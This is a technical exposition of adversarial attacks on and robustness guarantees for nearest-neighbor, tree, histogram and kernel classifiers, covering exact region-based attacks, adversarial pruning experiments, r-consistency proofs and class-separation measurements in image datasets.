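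For 1-NN with Euclidean distance, each training example has a region called its Voronoi cell, which contains all points closer to it than to any other training example. A point $z$ is at least as close to $a$ as to $c$ if $\|z-a\|^2\le\|z-c\|^2$. The term $\|z\|^2$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a linear inequality:

$$2(c-a)\cdot z\ \le\ \|c\|^2-\|a\|^2.$$

Each cell is therefore a convex region bounded by at most $n-1$ flat walls. The region-based attack finds the point closest to $x$ in every cell whose label differs from the prediction at $x$, then returns the closest of these points. No adversarial example can be closer, since the cells cover all of space. Finding the closest point in one cell means minimizing a distance subject to linear inequalities. This is a quadratic program if the attacker's metric is Euclidean and a linear program if it is the sup norm, and standard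 solvers handle both in polynomial time.

In the example where the direct attack failed, the input at $(0,0)$ had a same-class training example at $(0.5,0)$ and opposite-class ones at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.1)$. The region-based attack solves one program for each opposite-class example and finds the point $(-0.16,0.36)$ in the cell of $(0,1.1)$, at a distance of 0.40. This moves the input toward the opposite-class example and slightly away from the same-class one. If the classifier still uses Euclidean distance but the attacker's limit is measured in the sup norm, the same cell is 0.30 away.

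Each leaf of a decision tree is one region, a box with at most as many walls as the tree has levels, so the exact attack is fast there too. Other methods have many more regions. $k$-NN can have one for every group of $k$ training examples, which is 1.3 billion for $k=3$ and 2,000 examples. In a random forest, a region is a combination of one leaf from each tree. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each allow up to $32^{100}$ combinations, about $10^{150}$, although many are empty.

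For such classifiers, Yang and colleagues searched only the regions containing the closest training examples whose labels differ from the prediction, using 50 regions for 3-NN and 100 for random forests. Every point this approximate attack returns changes the prediction, but a skipped region may contain a closer point that also does.

On 1-NN, the approximate attack was almost as good as the exact one. Its average perturbation on MNIST 1v7 was 0.073, compared with 0.070 for the exact attack. On 3-NN, the approximate attack found closer adversarial examples than every earlier attack on all nine datasets. Its average perturbation on MNIST 1v7 was 0.097, compared with 0.221 for the direct attack. Its advantage was smaller on random forests, where it was better than a general black-box attack on five datasets, worse on three and equal on one.

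### Faster attacks and the limits of exact ones

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell independently described the exact attack on 1-NN in 2019. So did Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, who also made it fast enough for the full MNIST dataset, with ten digits and 784 pixels. They started from a lower bound that requires no optimization. To make an opposite example $x_j$ the nearest neighbor, an attacker has to cross the plane halfway between $x_j$ and each same-class example $x_i$, and must therefore travel at least as far as the most distant of these planes. This gives

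$$\rho(f,x)\ \ge\ \min_{j\,\text{opposite}}\ \max_{i\,\text{same class}}\ \frac{\max\big(\|x-x_j\|^2-\|x-x_i\|^2,\,0\big)}{2\,\|x_j-x_i\|}.$$

The fraction is the distance from $x$ to the plane between $x_i$ and $x_j$, or zero if $x$ is on the other side. The example above has only one same-class training point, so the bound is exact and equals 0.40.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used this bound to skip cells. They sorted the opposite examples by distance, solved the quadratic program for the closest one, and discarded every other example whose lower bound exceeded the length of the shortest perturbation found so far. On MNIST, this reduced the number of quadratic programs per test input from about 54,000 to 2.5 on average. The exact perturbations had a mean Euclidean length of 1.49, compared with 1.37 for the lower bound and 1.85 for an attack that moves straight toward the nearest example of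 another class.

The lower bound also extends to $k$-NN. For an odd $k$ and two classes, the $(k+1)/2$-th smallest and the $(k+1)/2$-th largest values replace the minimum and the maximum. The amount of computation does not depend on $k$, but the bound becomes less informative. On a task with the digits 0 and 8, the true average for 1-NN was between 2.27 and 2.49, while for 9-NN, Wang, Liu and colleagues could only place it between 2.18 and 3.79.

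Later attacks lowered the upper end of this range. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) replaced the neighbors' vote with a smooth penalty so that the attack could use gradients. The penalty falls as the input moves toward selected examples of the wrong class and away from selected examples of the right one. The algorithm regularly updates both selections as the input moves. On 2,000 MNIST images of threes and fives, this attack took about 5 minutes for $k=5$, while the approximate region-based attack took 44 hours and found perturbations 5% longer. For $k=1$, where the exact minimum is known, the gradient attack's perturbations were 11% longer than the minimum. Unlike an exact attack, it cannot certify that no smaller perturbation exists.

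In 2021, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues again took a geometric approach in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*. Each cell of a higher-order Voronoi diagram contains the points that share the same $k$ nearest neighbors, and crossing a wall replaces one of those neighbors. Their algorithm starts in the test input's cell and repeatedly crosses the remaining wall closest to the input. When that wall leads to a cell with a different label, the algorithm has found the nearest adversarial example. If it runs out of time first, the distance it has reached is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

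The exact search is too slow for most data with $k>1$, so they tested a version that considers only a limited number of neighboring examples and isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. Averaged over seven datasets, its perturbations were 11% shorter than those of the best earlier attack for $k=3$, 8% for $k=5$ and 4% for $k=7$, but it sometimes took ten times as long. The difference was largest where the classes overlap. On Covtype, a dataset about forest types, the new attack needed an average Euclidean perturbation of 0.145 for 3-NN, compared with 0.239 for the approximate region-based attack. Robustness figures for $k>1$ that rely on the region-based attack can therefore be considerably too high.

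Complexity theory explains why nobody has found a fast exact attack for large $k$. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem under another name, calling the smallest change to an input that changes its label a "counterfactual explanation" of the prediction. For Euclidean distance, the paper gives an algorithm that runs in time $n^{O(k)}$, which is polynomial for any fixed $k$. It also proves that the problem is W[1]-hard in $k$, which means, under a standard assumption, that the exponent of $n$ has to grow with $k$. If $k$ is part of the input, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete.

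Even with a single neighbor, the difficulty of computing an exact attack depends on the classifier's metric. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, analyzed classifiers that copy the label of the closest of a set of stored points, which includes 1-NN. If the classifier uses Euclidean distance, computing the exact attack takes polynomial time, whether the attacker's limit is in the Euclidean distance, the sup norm or the $\ell_1$ distance (the sum of all absolute changes). If the classifier uses the sup norm, the problem is NP-hard for all three limits, because the points equally far from two examples no longer form a flat plane, as they do under Euclidean distance.

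### Experiments on nine datasets

Yang and colleagues tested adversarial pruning on the same nine two-class datasets as the 2018 defense. Besides Halfmoon, MNIST 1v7 and Covtype, they used Australian (credit applications), Cancer, Diabetes, the synthetic dataset Fourclass and two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They measured attacks in the sup norm, although their nearest-neighbor classifiers vote by Euclidean distance.

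They measure success by the defense score, which is the average distance to an adversarial example with a defense divided by the average without it, as in the previous section. Each classifier's average covers 100 test inputs that it labels correctly. For 1-NN on Covtype, the averages were 0.289 with pruning and 0.066 without, so the score is 4.38. A score below 1 means the defense made the classifier less robust.

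The pruning parameter was 0.3 on all datasets. Although the paper defines this parameter as half the required distance between classes, the published results only make sense if it is the whole distance. At a setting of 0.5, a required distance of 1 would leave only one class, since no two points with features between 0 and 1 are further apart than that in the sup norm. Yet both classes survived on several datasets. The setting 0.3 thus corresponds to a perturbation radius of 0.15. The results for 1-NN, under the exact attack, were:

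| Dataset | Training examples kept | Accuracy without and with pruning | Score: pruning | Score: 2018 defense | Score: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 93% | 80.5% / 82.0% | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.64 |
| Cancer | 98% | 95.0% / 95.0% | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Covtype | 71% | 72.5% / 68.5% | 4.38 | 4.38 | 0.61 |
| Diabetes | 67% | 69.5% / 66.0% | 4.69 | 4.69 | 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt v shirt | 61% | 80.0% / 76.5% | 2.59 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
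| Fashion-MNIST, dress v sandal | 87% | 100% / 98.0% | 1.19 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Fourclass | 68% | 100% / 75.0% | 3.09 | 3.09 | 0.93 |
| Halfmoon | 57% | 92.0% / 84.0% | 2.78 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| MNIST 1v7 | 86% | 97.5% / 96.5% | 1.39 | 1.06 | 0.88 |

Pruning matched the 2018 defense on four datasets and beat it on the other five. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the 2018 method approximating the Bayes-optimal classifier, while theirs approximates the r-optimal one. Adversarial training works well for neural networks but failed here. The altered examples it adds lie up to 0.3 away from the originals, so they can land next to an example of the other class and create the kind of conflict that pruning removes.

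The same pruned datasets also made other classifiers more robust. For 3-NN, the scores ranged from 1.13 on MNIST 1v7 to 3.31 on Covtype, though these were measured with the approximate attack. For trees and forests, the main alternative was robust splitting, which Chen and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It chooses each split of a tree by how well the split would work if an attacker could move nearby examples across it. Pruning scored higher on six of nine datasets for single trees and on seven of nine for forests. Robust splitting scored much higher on some of the others. For single trees on MNIST 1v7, it scored 3.97, while pruning scored 1.32.

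It makes sense that pruning helps trees. Two examples more than 0.3 apart in the sup norm differ by more than 0.3 in at least one feature, and splitting that feature halfway between them leaves a margin of more than 0.15 on each side. But a tree built in the usual way may split on a different feature, in which the examples are close together. Robust splitting directly discourages this.

### What the defense score leaves out

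The defense score covers only correctly labeled inputs, so a classifier can improve its score by mislabeling difficult inputs, or in the extreme case by giving every input the same label. The highest score in the table, 4.69 on Diabetes, comes from a classifier that may be close to this extreme. Pruning left 379 training examples in that case and 370 at the stricter setting of 0.5, where a 3-NN classifier trained on them gave every input the same label. The accuracy of 1-NN was 66% at both settings. On Fourclass, pruning tripled the average distance to an adversarial example, but the classifier went from labeling every test input correctly to mislabeling a quarter of them.

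Robust accuracy at a fixed radius, which the r-optimal classifier maximizes, would count these errors. It cannot be inferred from the average distances, because a few inputs with a very large robustness radius can raise the average while most inputs remain vulnerable. The accuracy figures are also rough. Each is based on 200 test examples, so the drop from 97.5% to 96.5% on MNIST 1v7 is a difference of two images.

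Using a single pruning parameter for all datasets made some of the accuracy losses larger than necessary. On Halfmoon, a setting of 0.1 kept 85% of the training examples and gave an accuracy of 91.5% and a score of 2.60. Raising it to 0.3 increased the score only to 2.78 and lowered accuracy by another 7.5 points. On MNIST 1v7, a setting of 0.1 deleted just three training images and had almost no effect, while 0.5 deleted nearly half of the training images and lowered accuracy to 81%, with a score of 1.69.

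Pruning also guarantees less robustness because it measures distance in the sup norm while 1-NN votes by Euclidean distance. Suppose that two training examples of different classes differ by 0.3 in one feature and by 0.05 in each of 24 others. A pruning setting of 0.3 puts this pair exactly at the limit. If 1-NN voted by sup-norm distance, an attacker would have to change some feature of the first example by 0.15 to reach the boundary. With Euclidean voting, the attacker only has to move all 25 features by 0.05 toward the second example. The attacked point then differs from the first example by 0.05 in every feature and from the second by 0.25 in a single feature, so its Euclidean distance to each is 0.25. The robustness radius is therefore a third of what the sup-norm gap suggests, which may be one reason why the average on MNIST 1v7 was only 0.097 even after pruning. Voting by the sup norm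 would restore the full margin, but by the result of Voráček and Hein, it would make the exact attack NP-hard.

The calculation uses 25 features because Yang and colleagues reduced all images to that number with principal component analysis, which replaces the pixels with the weighted sums of them that vary most across the dataset. They did so because nonparametric methods usually work better in few dimensions, and because the sup norm doesn't separate similar from dissimilar images when every pixel is either black or white. Any two different images of that kind are at distance 1, so pruning would treat all such pairs alike. But a real attacker changes pixels, and a perturbation of 0.097 in the reduced features does not translate into a change of 0.097 per pixel. The scores for images therefore measure how much pruning helps relative to no defense in the reduced space, and they cannot be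 compared directly with the robustness of neural networks that classify the original images.

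## 2020: which methods become robust as separated data grows

At the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri supplied the missing proof that classifiers trained on a pruned set can approach the highest possible robust accuracy. They began with data that is already r-separated, where pruning removes nothing, and asked which methods reach 100% robust accuracy as the sample grows. Nearest neighbors do, as do kernel classifiers whose weights fall quickly enough with distance, but histograms can fail however large the sample is.

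### r-consistency

In classical statistics, a method is consistent if its accuracy approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier as the sample grows. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define a counterpart for robust accuracy. Let $A_r^*$ be the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can have at radius $r$ on a given distribution. A method $M$ is r-consistent if for every distribution, all $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and every $\gamma$ between 0 and $r$, there is a sample size $N$ such that for all $n\ge N$

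$$P\big[A_{r-\gamma}(M(S_n))\ \ge\ A_r^*-\varepsilon\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The definition of ordinary consistency also contains $\varepsilon$, a small shortfall, and $\delta$, the chance of an unlucky sample, but not the slack $\gamma$. With this slack, the method has to match the best robust accuracy at radius $r$ while withstanding perturbations only up to $r-\gamma$.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri include the slack because a finite sample may not determine the exact boundary when the gap between the classes is barely wide enough. Suppose positive inputs lie between 0 and 0.4, negative ones between 0.6 and 1, and no input lies exactly at 0.4 or 0.6. At $r=0.1$, only a boundary at exactly 0.5 gives a robust accuracy of 100%. If the largest positive training example is 0.397 and the smallest negative one is 0.601, the boundary of 1-NN lies at 0.499. An attacker can then move a positive input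 at 0.3995 across it with a perturbation of 0.1. A slack of 0.001 reduces the perturbation radius to 0.099, so the attacker can't move any input across the boundary.

On r-separated data, $A_r^*$ is 1, so an r-consistent method approaches 100% robust accuracy at every radius below $r$. On other data, the best possible robust accuracy at $r-\gamma$ may be higher than $A_r^*$, and an r-consistent method need not approach it.

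### Stone's conditions and a stronger one

In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved a theorem that covers the accuracy of all weight functions. Let $X$ be a new input from the same distribution as the training examples, and let $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ be 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A weight function is consistent if it meets three conditions for every distribution:

1. There is a constant $c$ such that $E\big[\sum_i w_i(X)f(x_i)\big]\le c\,E[f(X)]$ for every nonnegative function $f$ with a finite mean.
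2. For every $a>0$, $E\big[\sum_i w_i(X)\,\mathbf 1\{\mathrm{dist}(x_i,X)>a\}\big]$ goes to 0 as $n$ grows.
3. $E\big[\max_i w_i(X)\big]$ goes to 0 as $n$ grows.

The first condition prevents any small region of the input space from supplying a disproportionate share of the votes. The second makes the vote local, because examples at any fixed distance from the input eventually lose their weight. The third prevents any single example from deciding the vote, so random label errors average out.

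For $k$-NN, every voting neighbor has weight $1/k$, so the third condition requires $k$ to grow without limit. The second requires $k/n$ to go to zero, since otherwise the neighbors would include a fixed share of the sample. In their 2021 paper, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call these two requirements "precision" and "locality".

On r-separated data, the second condition is enough for accuracy. Once nearly all the weight belongs to examples within $2r$ of the input, nearly all the votes are for the right label, and there is no noise to average out. This doesn't ensure robustness, because Stone's conditions apply only where inputs occur, not in the gap between the classes.

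Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore strengthen the second condition and drop the other two. They proved that a weight function is r-consistent on an r-separated distribution if, for all $0<a<b$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}E\Big[\sup_{x'\in B(X,a)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x')\,\mathbf 1\{\mathrm{dist}(x_i,x')>b\}\Big]=0.$$

The supremum picks the worst point $x'$ in the ball of radius $a$ around the input. Distant examples must lose their weight even there.

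To see why this helps, suppose an attacker moves a positive input by at most $r-\gamma$. Every negative example was more than $2r$ from the input, so it is still more than $r+\gamma$ from the new point. If we set $a=r-\gamma$ and $b=r$, the condition covers all of these negative examples, and their total weight goes to zero. The condition never requires examples closer than $a$ to lose their weight. It could not reasonably do so, because at a point in the middle of the gap the nearest training example may itself be that far away, and some examples must keep their weight for the classifier to make a prediction.

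### The proof with small balls

An attacker can choose among infinitely many points, and the classifier has to be right at all of them. In 2018, Wang and colleagues handled this by bounding the error of the vote in every ball at once, so they needed a $k$ of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$. On separated data, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri need only a finite number of small balls.

1. Choose a small radius $\gamma$ and cover all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs with finitely many balls of this radius, leaving out any ball that has probability zero. Each remaining ball contains at least some share $\alpha>0$ of all inputs. Such a cover exists for any distribution on a bounded region of ordinary space, and more generally on any space that finitely many balls of each given radius can cover.
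2. Suppose there is a bad point $x^*$ within $r-3\gamma$ of one of these balls, where examples further than $r$ away hold at least a third of the weight. Every input in that ball is within $r-\gamma$ of $x^*$. For all of these inputs, the supremum in the condition is therefore at least 1/3, and its average over all inputs is at least $\alpha/3$. Since the expected value of this average goes to zero, the probability that a bad point exists goes to zero too.
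3. A ball contains inputs of only one class, because its diameter $2\gamma$ is smaller than the gap. If the class is positive, every negative example is more than $2r-2\gamma$ from every point of the ball, and so more than $r+\gamma$ from any point within $r-3\gamma$ of it. Without bad points, all negative examples together have less than a third of the weight at such a point, and the vote is positive.

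The classifier is therefore correct on every input in the balls, with a robustness radius of at least $r-3\gamma$. For $r=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, this radius is at least 0.07. Smaller balls bring the guaranteed radius closer to 0.1, but there are more of them and each contains a smaller share of the inputs, so the argument needs more data.

The condition controls only an average over inputs. This is enough to exclude bad points everywhere that matters, because one bad point spoils the average for a whole ball of inputs.

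### Nearest neighbors with any slowly growing k

For $k$-NN, the new condition holds whenever $k/n$ goes to zero. With enough data, each small ball contains at least $n\alpha/2$ training examples, which is more than $k$. If an attacker moves an input from the ball by at most $a$, these examples are all within $a+2\gamma$ of the new point. The $k$ nearest neighbors are therefore also within $a+2\gamma$, which is at most $b$ for small $\gamma$. With $b=r$, all $k$ neighbors belong to the right class, so the vote is unanimous.

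This works for any constant $k$, including $k=1$, and for any $k$ that grows more slowly than the sample size, such as $\sqrt n$. When labels are uncertain, however, a constant $k$ leaves no robustness in the limit.

Some upper limit on $k$ is necessary. Suppose an isolated cluster of positive inputs makes up 4% of a distribution and all other inputs are negative. If $k$ is a tenth of the sample size, positive examples can get at most about 40% of the votes, so the classifier misclassifies the entire cluster. If $k=\sqrt n$, a sample of 10,000 gives $k=100$, and the cluster contains about 400 examples, enough to supply all 100 neighbors.

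For constant $k$, the result adds little to what Wang and colleagues had proved about regions where the label is certain. Its new contributions are the range of growing $k$ and, more importantly, a criterion that one can check for other methods.

### Histograms and the label of empty cells

Histogram classifiers are consistent if the maximum number of examples per cell grows without limit but more slowly than the sample. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give a one-dimensional example in which these classifiers are not r-consistent. Positive inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 0.25, and negative inputs between 0.5 and 1. The gap is 0.25, so the distribution is 0.1-separated.

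The histogram first splits the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5. The left half contains many examples, so the histogram splits it again at 0.25. All positive examples lie to the left of this second split. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 is empty, so the histogram never splits it and gives it the default label, which is negative. The classifier's boundary therefore lies at 0.25, at the edge of the positive class.

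An attacker with a perturbation radius of 0.1 can move every positive input above 0.15, or 40% of the positive inputs, into the empty cell. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give a robust accuracy of 0.8, which is right if the two classes are equally likely. If a share $p$ of the inputs is positive, robust accuracy is $1-0.4p$. Both values assume that the attacker must stay between 0 and 1. The default label also applies outside the starting interval, so if inputs below 0 were allowed, positive inputs below 0.1 would be vulnerable too, and robust accuracy would be 0.6 for equally likely classes.

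More data does not move the boundary, and ordinary accuracy is 100% because no input falls into the empty cell. The 1-NN boundary, by contrast, approaches 0.375, the middle of the gap, which leaves a margin of 0.125 on each side.

Changing the default label to positive would not solve the problem. The boundary would then lie at 0.5, and an attacker could move the negative inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 across it. Robust accuracy would be 0.9 if the classes were equally likely. The cell walls lie at fixed fractions of the starting interval, so they fall in the middle of a gap only by chance.

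### Kernels that fall too slowly

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that a kernel classifier is r-consistent on r-separated data if the bandwidth $h$ goes to zero and the kernel satisfies

$$\lim_{u\to\infty}\frac{K(cu)}{K(u)}=0\qquad\text{for every } c>1.$$

When two examples are both many bandwidths away, the further one must have negligible weight relative to the closer one, even if the difference in distance is small. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition, since $K(cu)/K(u)=e^{-(c^2-1)u^2}$. At ten bandwidths, an example that is 10% further away has less than a billionth of the closer one's weight. The kernel $K(u)=1/(1+u^2)$ fails the condition because the ratio approaches $1/c^2$, so an example that is 10% further away still has about 83% of the closer one's weight at large distances.

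The proof again uses the small balls. At a point to which an attacker can move an input, a share of at least $\alpha/2$ of the training examples lies within $a+2\gamma$. Any example further than $b$ has at most $K(b/h)/K((a+2\gamma)/h)$ times the weight of one of these. The total weight of all distant examples is therefore at most

$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{K(b/h)}{K\big((a+2\gamma)/h\big)},$$

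which goes to zero as $h$ shrinks. The classical theory also requires that $h$ shrink slowly enough for many examples to fall within one bandwidth. That requirement disappears here, just as the lower limit on $k$ did, because there is no label noise to average out.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example to show that some condition on the kernel is needed, but as printed it does not work. In the example, 10% of the data lies at $-1$ and is negative, and the other 90% lies at $+1$ and is positive. They state that the kernel $K(u)=e^{-\min(|u|,\,0.2)^2}$ satisfies Stone's conditions but does not give a robust classifier at radius 0.3. This kernel never falls below $e^{-0.04}$, which is about 0.96. At $-1$, the negative examples have a total unnormalized weight of 0.1, while the positive ones, at distance 2, have $0.9\times0.96=0.86$, so the classifier labels $-1$ as positive. Its accuracy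 is 90% on data where 100% is possible, so it violates Stone's second condition, and the example shows nothing about robustness in particular.

The same two inputs do give a valid counterexample with the kernel $1/(1+u^2)$. On the line, this kernel satisfies the classical requirements for consistency, provided that $h$ goes to zero slowly enough. Consider the point at distance $s$ from $-1$ on the way to $+1$, and suppose that exactly a tenth of the training examples are negative. The classifier predicts "negative" there if

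$$\frac{0.1}{1+s^2/h^2}>\frac{0.9}{1+(2-s)^2/h^2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad (2-s)^2>9s^2+8h^2.$$

At $s=0$ this holds for every $h$ below 0.7, so the classifier is perfectly accurate. As $h$ goes to zero, the inequality becomes $2-s>3s$, or $s<0.5$. The robustness radius at $-1$ therefore approaches 0.5, although the middle of the gap is at distance 1. For the Gaussian kernel, the corresponding inequality is

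$$s<1-\frac{h^2\ln 9}{4},$$

and the robustness radius approaches 1.

| Bandwidth $h$ | Robustness radius at $-1$ with $1/(1+u^2)$ | Robustness radius at $-1$ with the Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.863 |
| 0.1 | 0.493 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

At a perturbation radius of 0.6, the distribution is r-separated and the Gaussian kernel reaches 100% robust accuracy, but the other kernel stays at 90%. The point $-0.4$ is 0.6 from the negative examples and 1.4 from the positive ones. At that point, the other kernel's weights all shrink in proportion to $h^2$, so the positive examples keep about 62% of the total weight however small the bandwidth $h$ is.

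The slow kernel fails because one class is nine times as common as the other. If the classes were equally common, both kernels would put the boundary in the middle. If only 1% of the examples were negative, the slow kernel's robustness radius would approach only 0.18. A higher power reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 10% negative examples, the radius approaches 0.73 for $1/(1+u^4)$ and 0.89 for $1/(1+u^{10})$.

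Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open which condition on the kernel is necessary, but the two-point example partly answers this. If $K(cu)/K(u)$ does not go to zero for some $c>1$ as $u$ grows, the ratio exceeds some fixed positive number at arbitrarily large $u$. For a suitable sequence of shrinking bandwidths, one can then make the rarer class so rare that it loses the vote at a point $c$ times closer to it than to the other class. So for kernels that decrease with distance, no condition weaker than $K(cu)/K(u) \to 0$ for every $c>1$ can guarantee robustness on all separated data and for all such bandwidth sequences.

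Kernels that drop to exactly zero have another problem, since they can leave a point with no examples to determine its label. The simplest is the window kernel, which counts all examples within distance $h$ equally and ignores the rest. Spiegelman and Sacks (1980), in *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression*, showed that window estimates share the universal consistency that Stone had proved for nearest neighbors. But when $h$ is small, no examples lie within $h$ of the middle of the gap, so the classifier needs a default label there, like a histogram in an empty cell. On the two-point data with a negative default, the positive inputs have a robustness radius of only $h$.

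The Gaussian kernel can have the same problem on a computer, since standard double-precision arithmetic rounds $e^{-u^2}$ to zero when $u$ exceeds about 27. With a small bandwidth, an implementation has to compare the logarithms of the weights to get the labels the theorem guarantees.

### Pruned data from any distribution

When the classes overlap or lie too close together, no classifier reaches 100% robust accuracy, and $A_r^*$ is below 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that adversarial pruning followed by a suitable weight function is still r-consistent. Let $S_r$ be the largest r-separated subset of the training data, with $m$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_m$. For any point $x'$, let $D_b(x')$ be the total weight that the method, after pruning, gives to examples further than $b$ from $x'$. The condition is that for all $0<a<b$

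$$E\Big[\frac1m\sum_{i\le m}\ \sup_{x'\in B(x_i,a)}D_b(x')\Big]\ \to\ 0\qquad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

This condition averages over the training examples left after pruning, rather than over new inputs as the earlier one did, because the pruned set is always separated and the distribution may not be.

The condition holds for $k$-NN whenever $k/n$ goes to zero, and for the same kernels as before. Pruning cannot delete enough points to break the condition. Keeping only the more common class always gives a separated set, so the largest separated set has size $m \ge n/2$, and $k/m$ is at most $2k/n$.

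The proof compares robust accuracy on the training set with robust accuracy on the distribution.

1. After pruning, the classifier is right at every point within $r-\gamma$ of nearly all the remaining examples. Its robust accuracy on the full training set is therefore at least $m/n$ minus a small error.
2. As before, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above $m/n$ on the training set at radius $r$. This includes the r-optimal classifier, whose robust accuracy on a large training set is close to $A_r^*$. Hence $m/n$ is at least $A_r^*$, again minus a small error.
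3. Robust accuracy on the training set carries over to new inputs, at a slightly smaller radius. If the classifier is right and robust at one example in a ball of radius $\gamma$, it gives the same label to the whole ball and is robust at $r-2\gamma$ throughout. There are only finitely many ways to assign labels to finitely many balls. With enough data, the share of correct labels in the sample is close to its expected value for all these assignments at once.

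The last step works for any classifier, not only for weight functions. In the limit, no method can overfit in robust accuracy. If a classifier withstands perturbations of size $r$ on some share of its training data, it withstands slightly smaller ones on nearly the same share of new inputs. Ordinary accuracy has no comparable guarantee, since on the data with 70% positive and 30% negative labels, 1-NN labels every training example correctly but only 58% of new inputs.

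On that data, adversarial pruning deletes the negative examples from a large sample, as the 2018 defense does. 1-NN then reaches 70% robust accuracy, the highest possible.

In 2018, Wang and colleagues decided against keeping the largest separated subset because it can change a great deal from one sample to the next. The result also answers this objection, because its proof uses only the size of the subset. Two samples may lead to different subsets and boundaries, but the robust accuracy will be close to $A_r^*$ or above it for both.

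Individual predictions and ordinary accuracy can still vary from sample to sample. r-consistency only implies that ordinary accuracy is not much lower than $A_r^*$, which is 80% in the earlier example where the label changes at 0.5.

The theorem covers two classes and exact pruning. With three or more classes, greedy pruning may keep far fewer examples than the largest separated subset contains, and the first two steps are no longer compatible. The theorem also does not cover decision trees, which are not weight functions, although Yang and colleagues found that pruning made them more robust on all nine datasets.

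### Experiments on half-moons

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested whether the limiting behavior also appears in finite samples by training 1-NN and histogram classifiers on increasing amounts of Halfmoon data, which forms two interlocking crescents. They measured robust accuracy instead of the previous year's defense score, and their attacks used the sup norm. For 1-NN, they ran the exact region-based attack.

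An exact attack on a histogram is simpler because every cell is a square. An attacker at $x$ can reach a cell with center $c$ and side length $\ell$ with a perturbation of size $r$ exactly when the sup-norm distance from $x$ to $c$ is at most $\ell/2+r$. The attack only needs to check this condition for each cell with the wrong label.

In the first setting the crescents had no noise and were already 0.1-separated, so there was no pruning, and the perturbation radius was 0.1. In the second, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 blurred the crescents. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri pruned the training data at $r=0.1$ and attacked at 0.09, which corresponds to a slack of 0.01. With growing samples, robust accuracy approached these values:

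| Data | 1-NN | Histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| With noise, after pruning | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A classifier that always predicts "negative" would get a value of 0.5 on two equally common classes. The histogram is worse here than in the one-dimensional example because a crescent without noise is a thin curve in the plane. As the sample grows, the cells along the curve shrink and more empty cells with a negative label appear beside the positive inputs, so additional data made the histogram less robust. Noise spreads the examples over a wider band, leaving fewer empty cells near them, which may be why the histogram did better on the noisy data.

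The theorem predicts the 1.0 for 1-NN. The 0.8 is harder to judge because Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri do not report $A_r^*$ for the noisy crescents. The experiments use a single two-dimensional dataset and test the theory only at its two extremes, leaving out kernel classifiers and larger values of $k$.

### Whether training algorithms are to blame

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri consider three explanations for adversarial examples: the classes may be very close together, robust classification may need more data than accurate classification, or the training algorithms may be the cause. They think the first is implausible for real data. For nonparametric methods, they conclude that "it is mostly the training algorithms that are responsible", and they suggest that decades of work on accuracy may have reduced robustness.

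The results support this for very large samples. A histogram and a nearest-neighbor rule are both perfectly accurate in the limit on the same separated data, but only the nearest-neighbor rule is robust, so the difference must come from the algorithm. Designers can use the condition on distant weights to check how a method assigns labels in regions without data.

The theorems don't rule out the second explanation, however, because they give no rate of convergence. The sample size $N$ in the definition may depend on the distribution and can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the data consists of a million equally likely, well-separated clusters with arbitrary labels. A sample of 100,000 examples reaches fewer than 10% of the clusters, and every method has to guess on the rest. 1-NN is r-consistent on this distribution too, but with 100,000 examples it would be neither robust nor accurate.

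## 2020: measuring the distance between classes in image datasets

The convergence theorems for nearest neighbors and kernel classifiers guarantee 100% robust accuracy in the limit only if the classes are r-separated. In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. In all four, apart from a few duplicate or noisy images, the distance was more than twice the perturbation radius that researchers usually test. They also proved that every r-separated distribution has a classifier with perfect robust accuracy, and concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. The proof is simple and correct, but the conclusion about images is less secure because a gap in a sample is weak evidence of a gap in the distribution.

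### Distances in four datasets

For each training and test image, Yang and colleagues found the closest training image with a different label, using the sup norm on pixel values between 0 and 1. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs and cats).

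| Dataset | Usual perturbation radius | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

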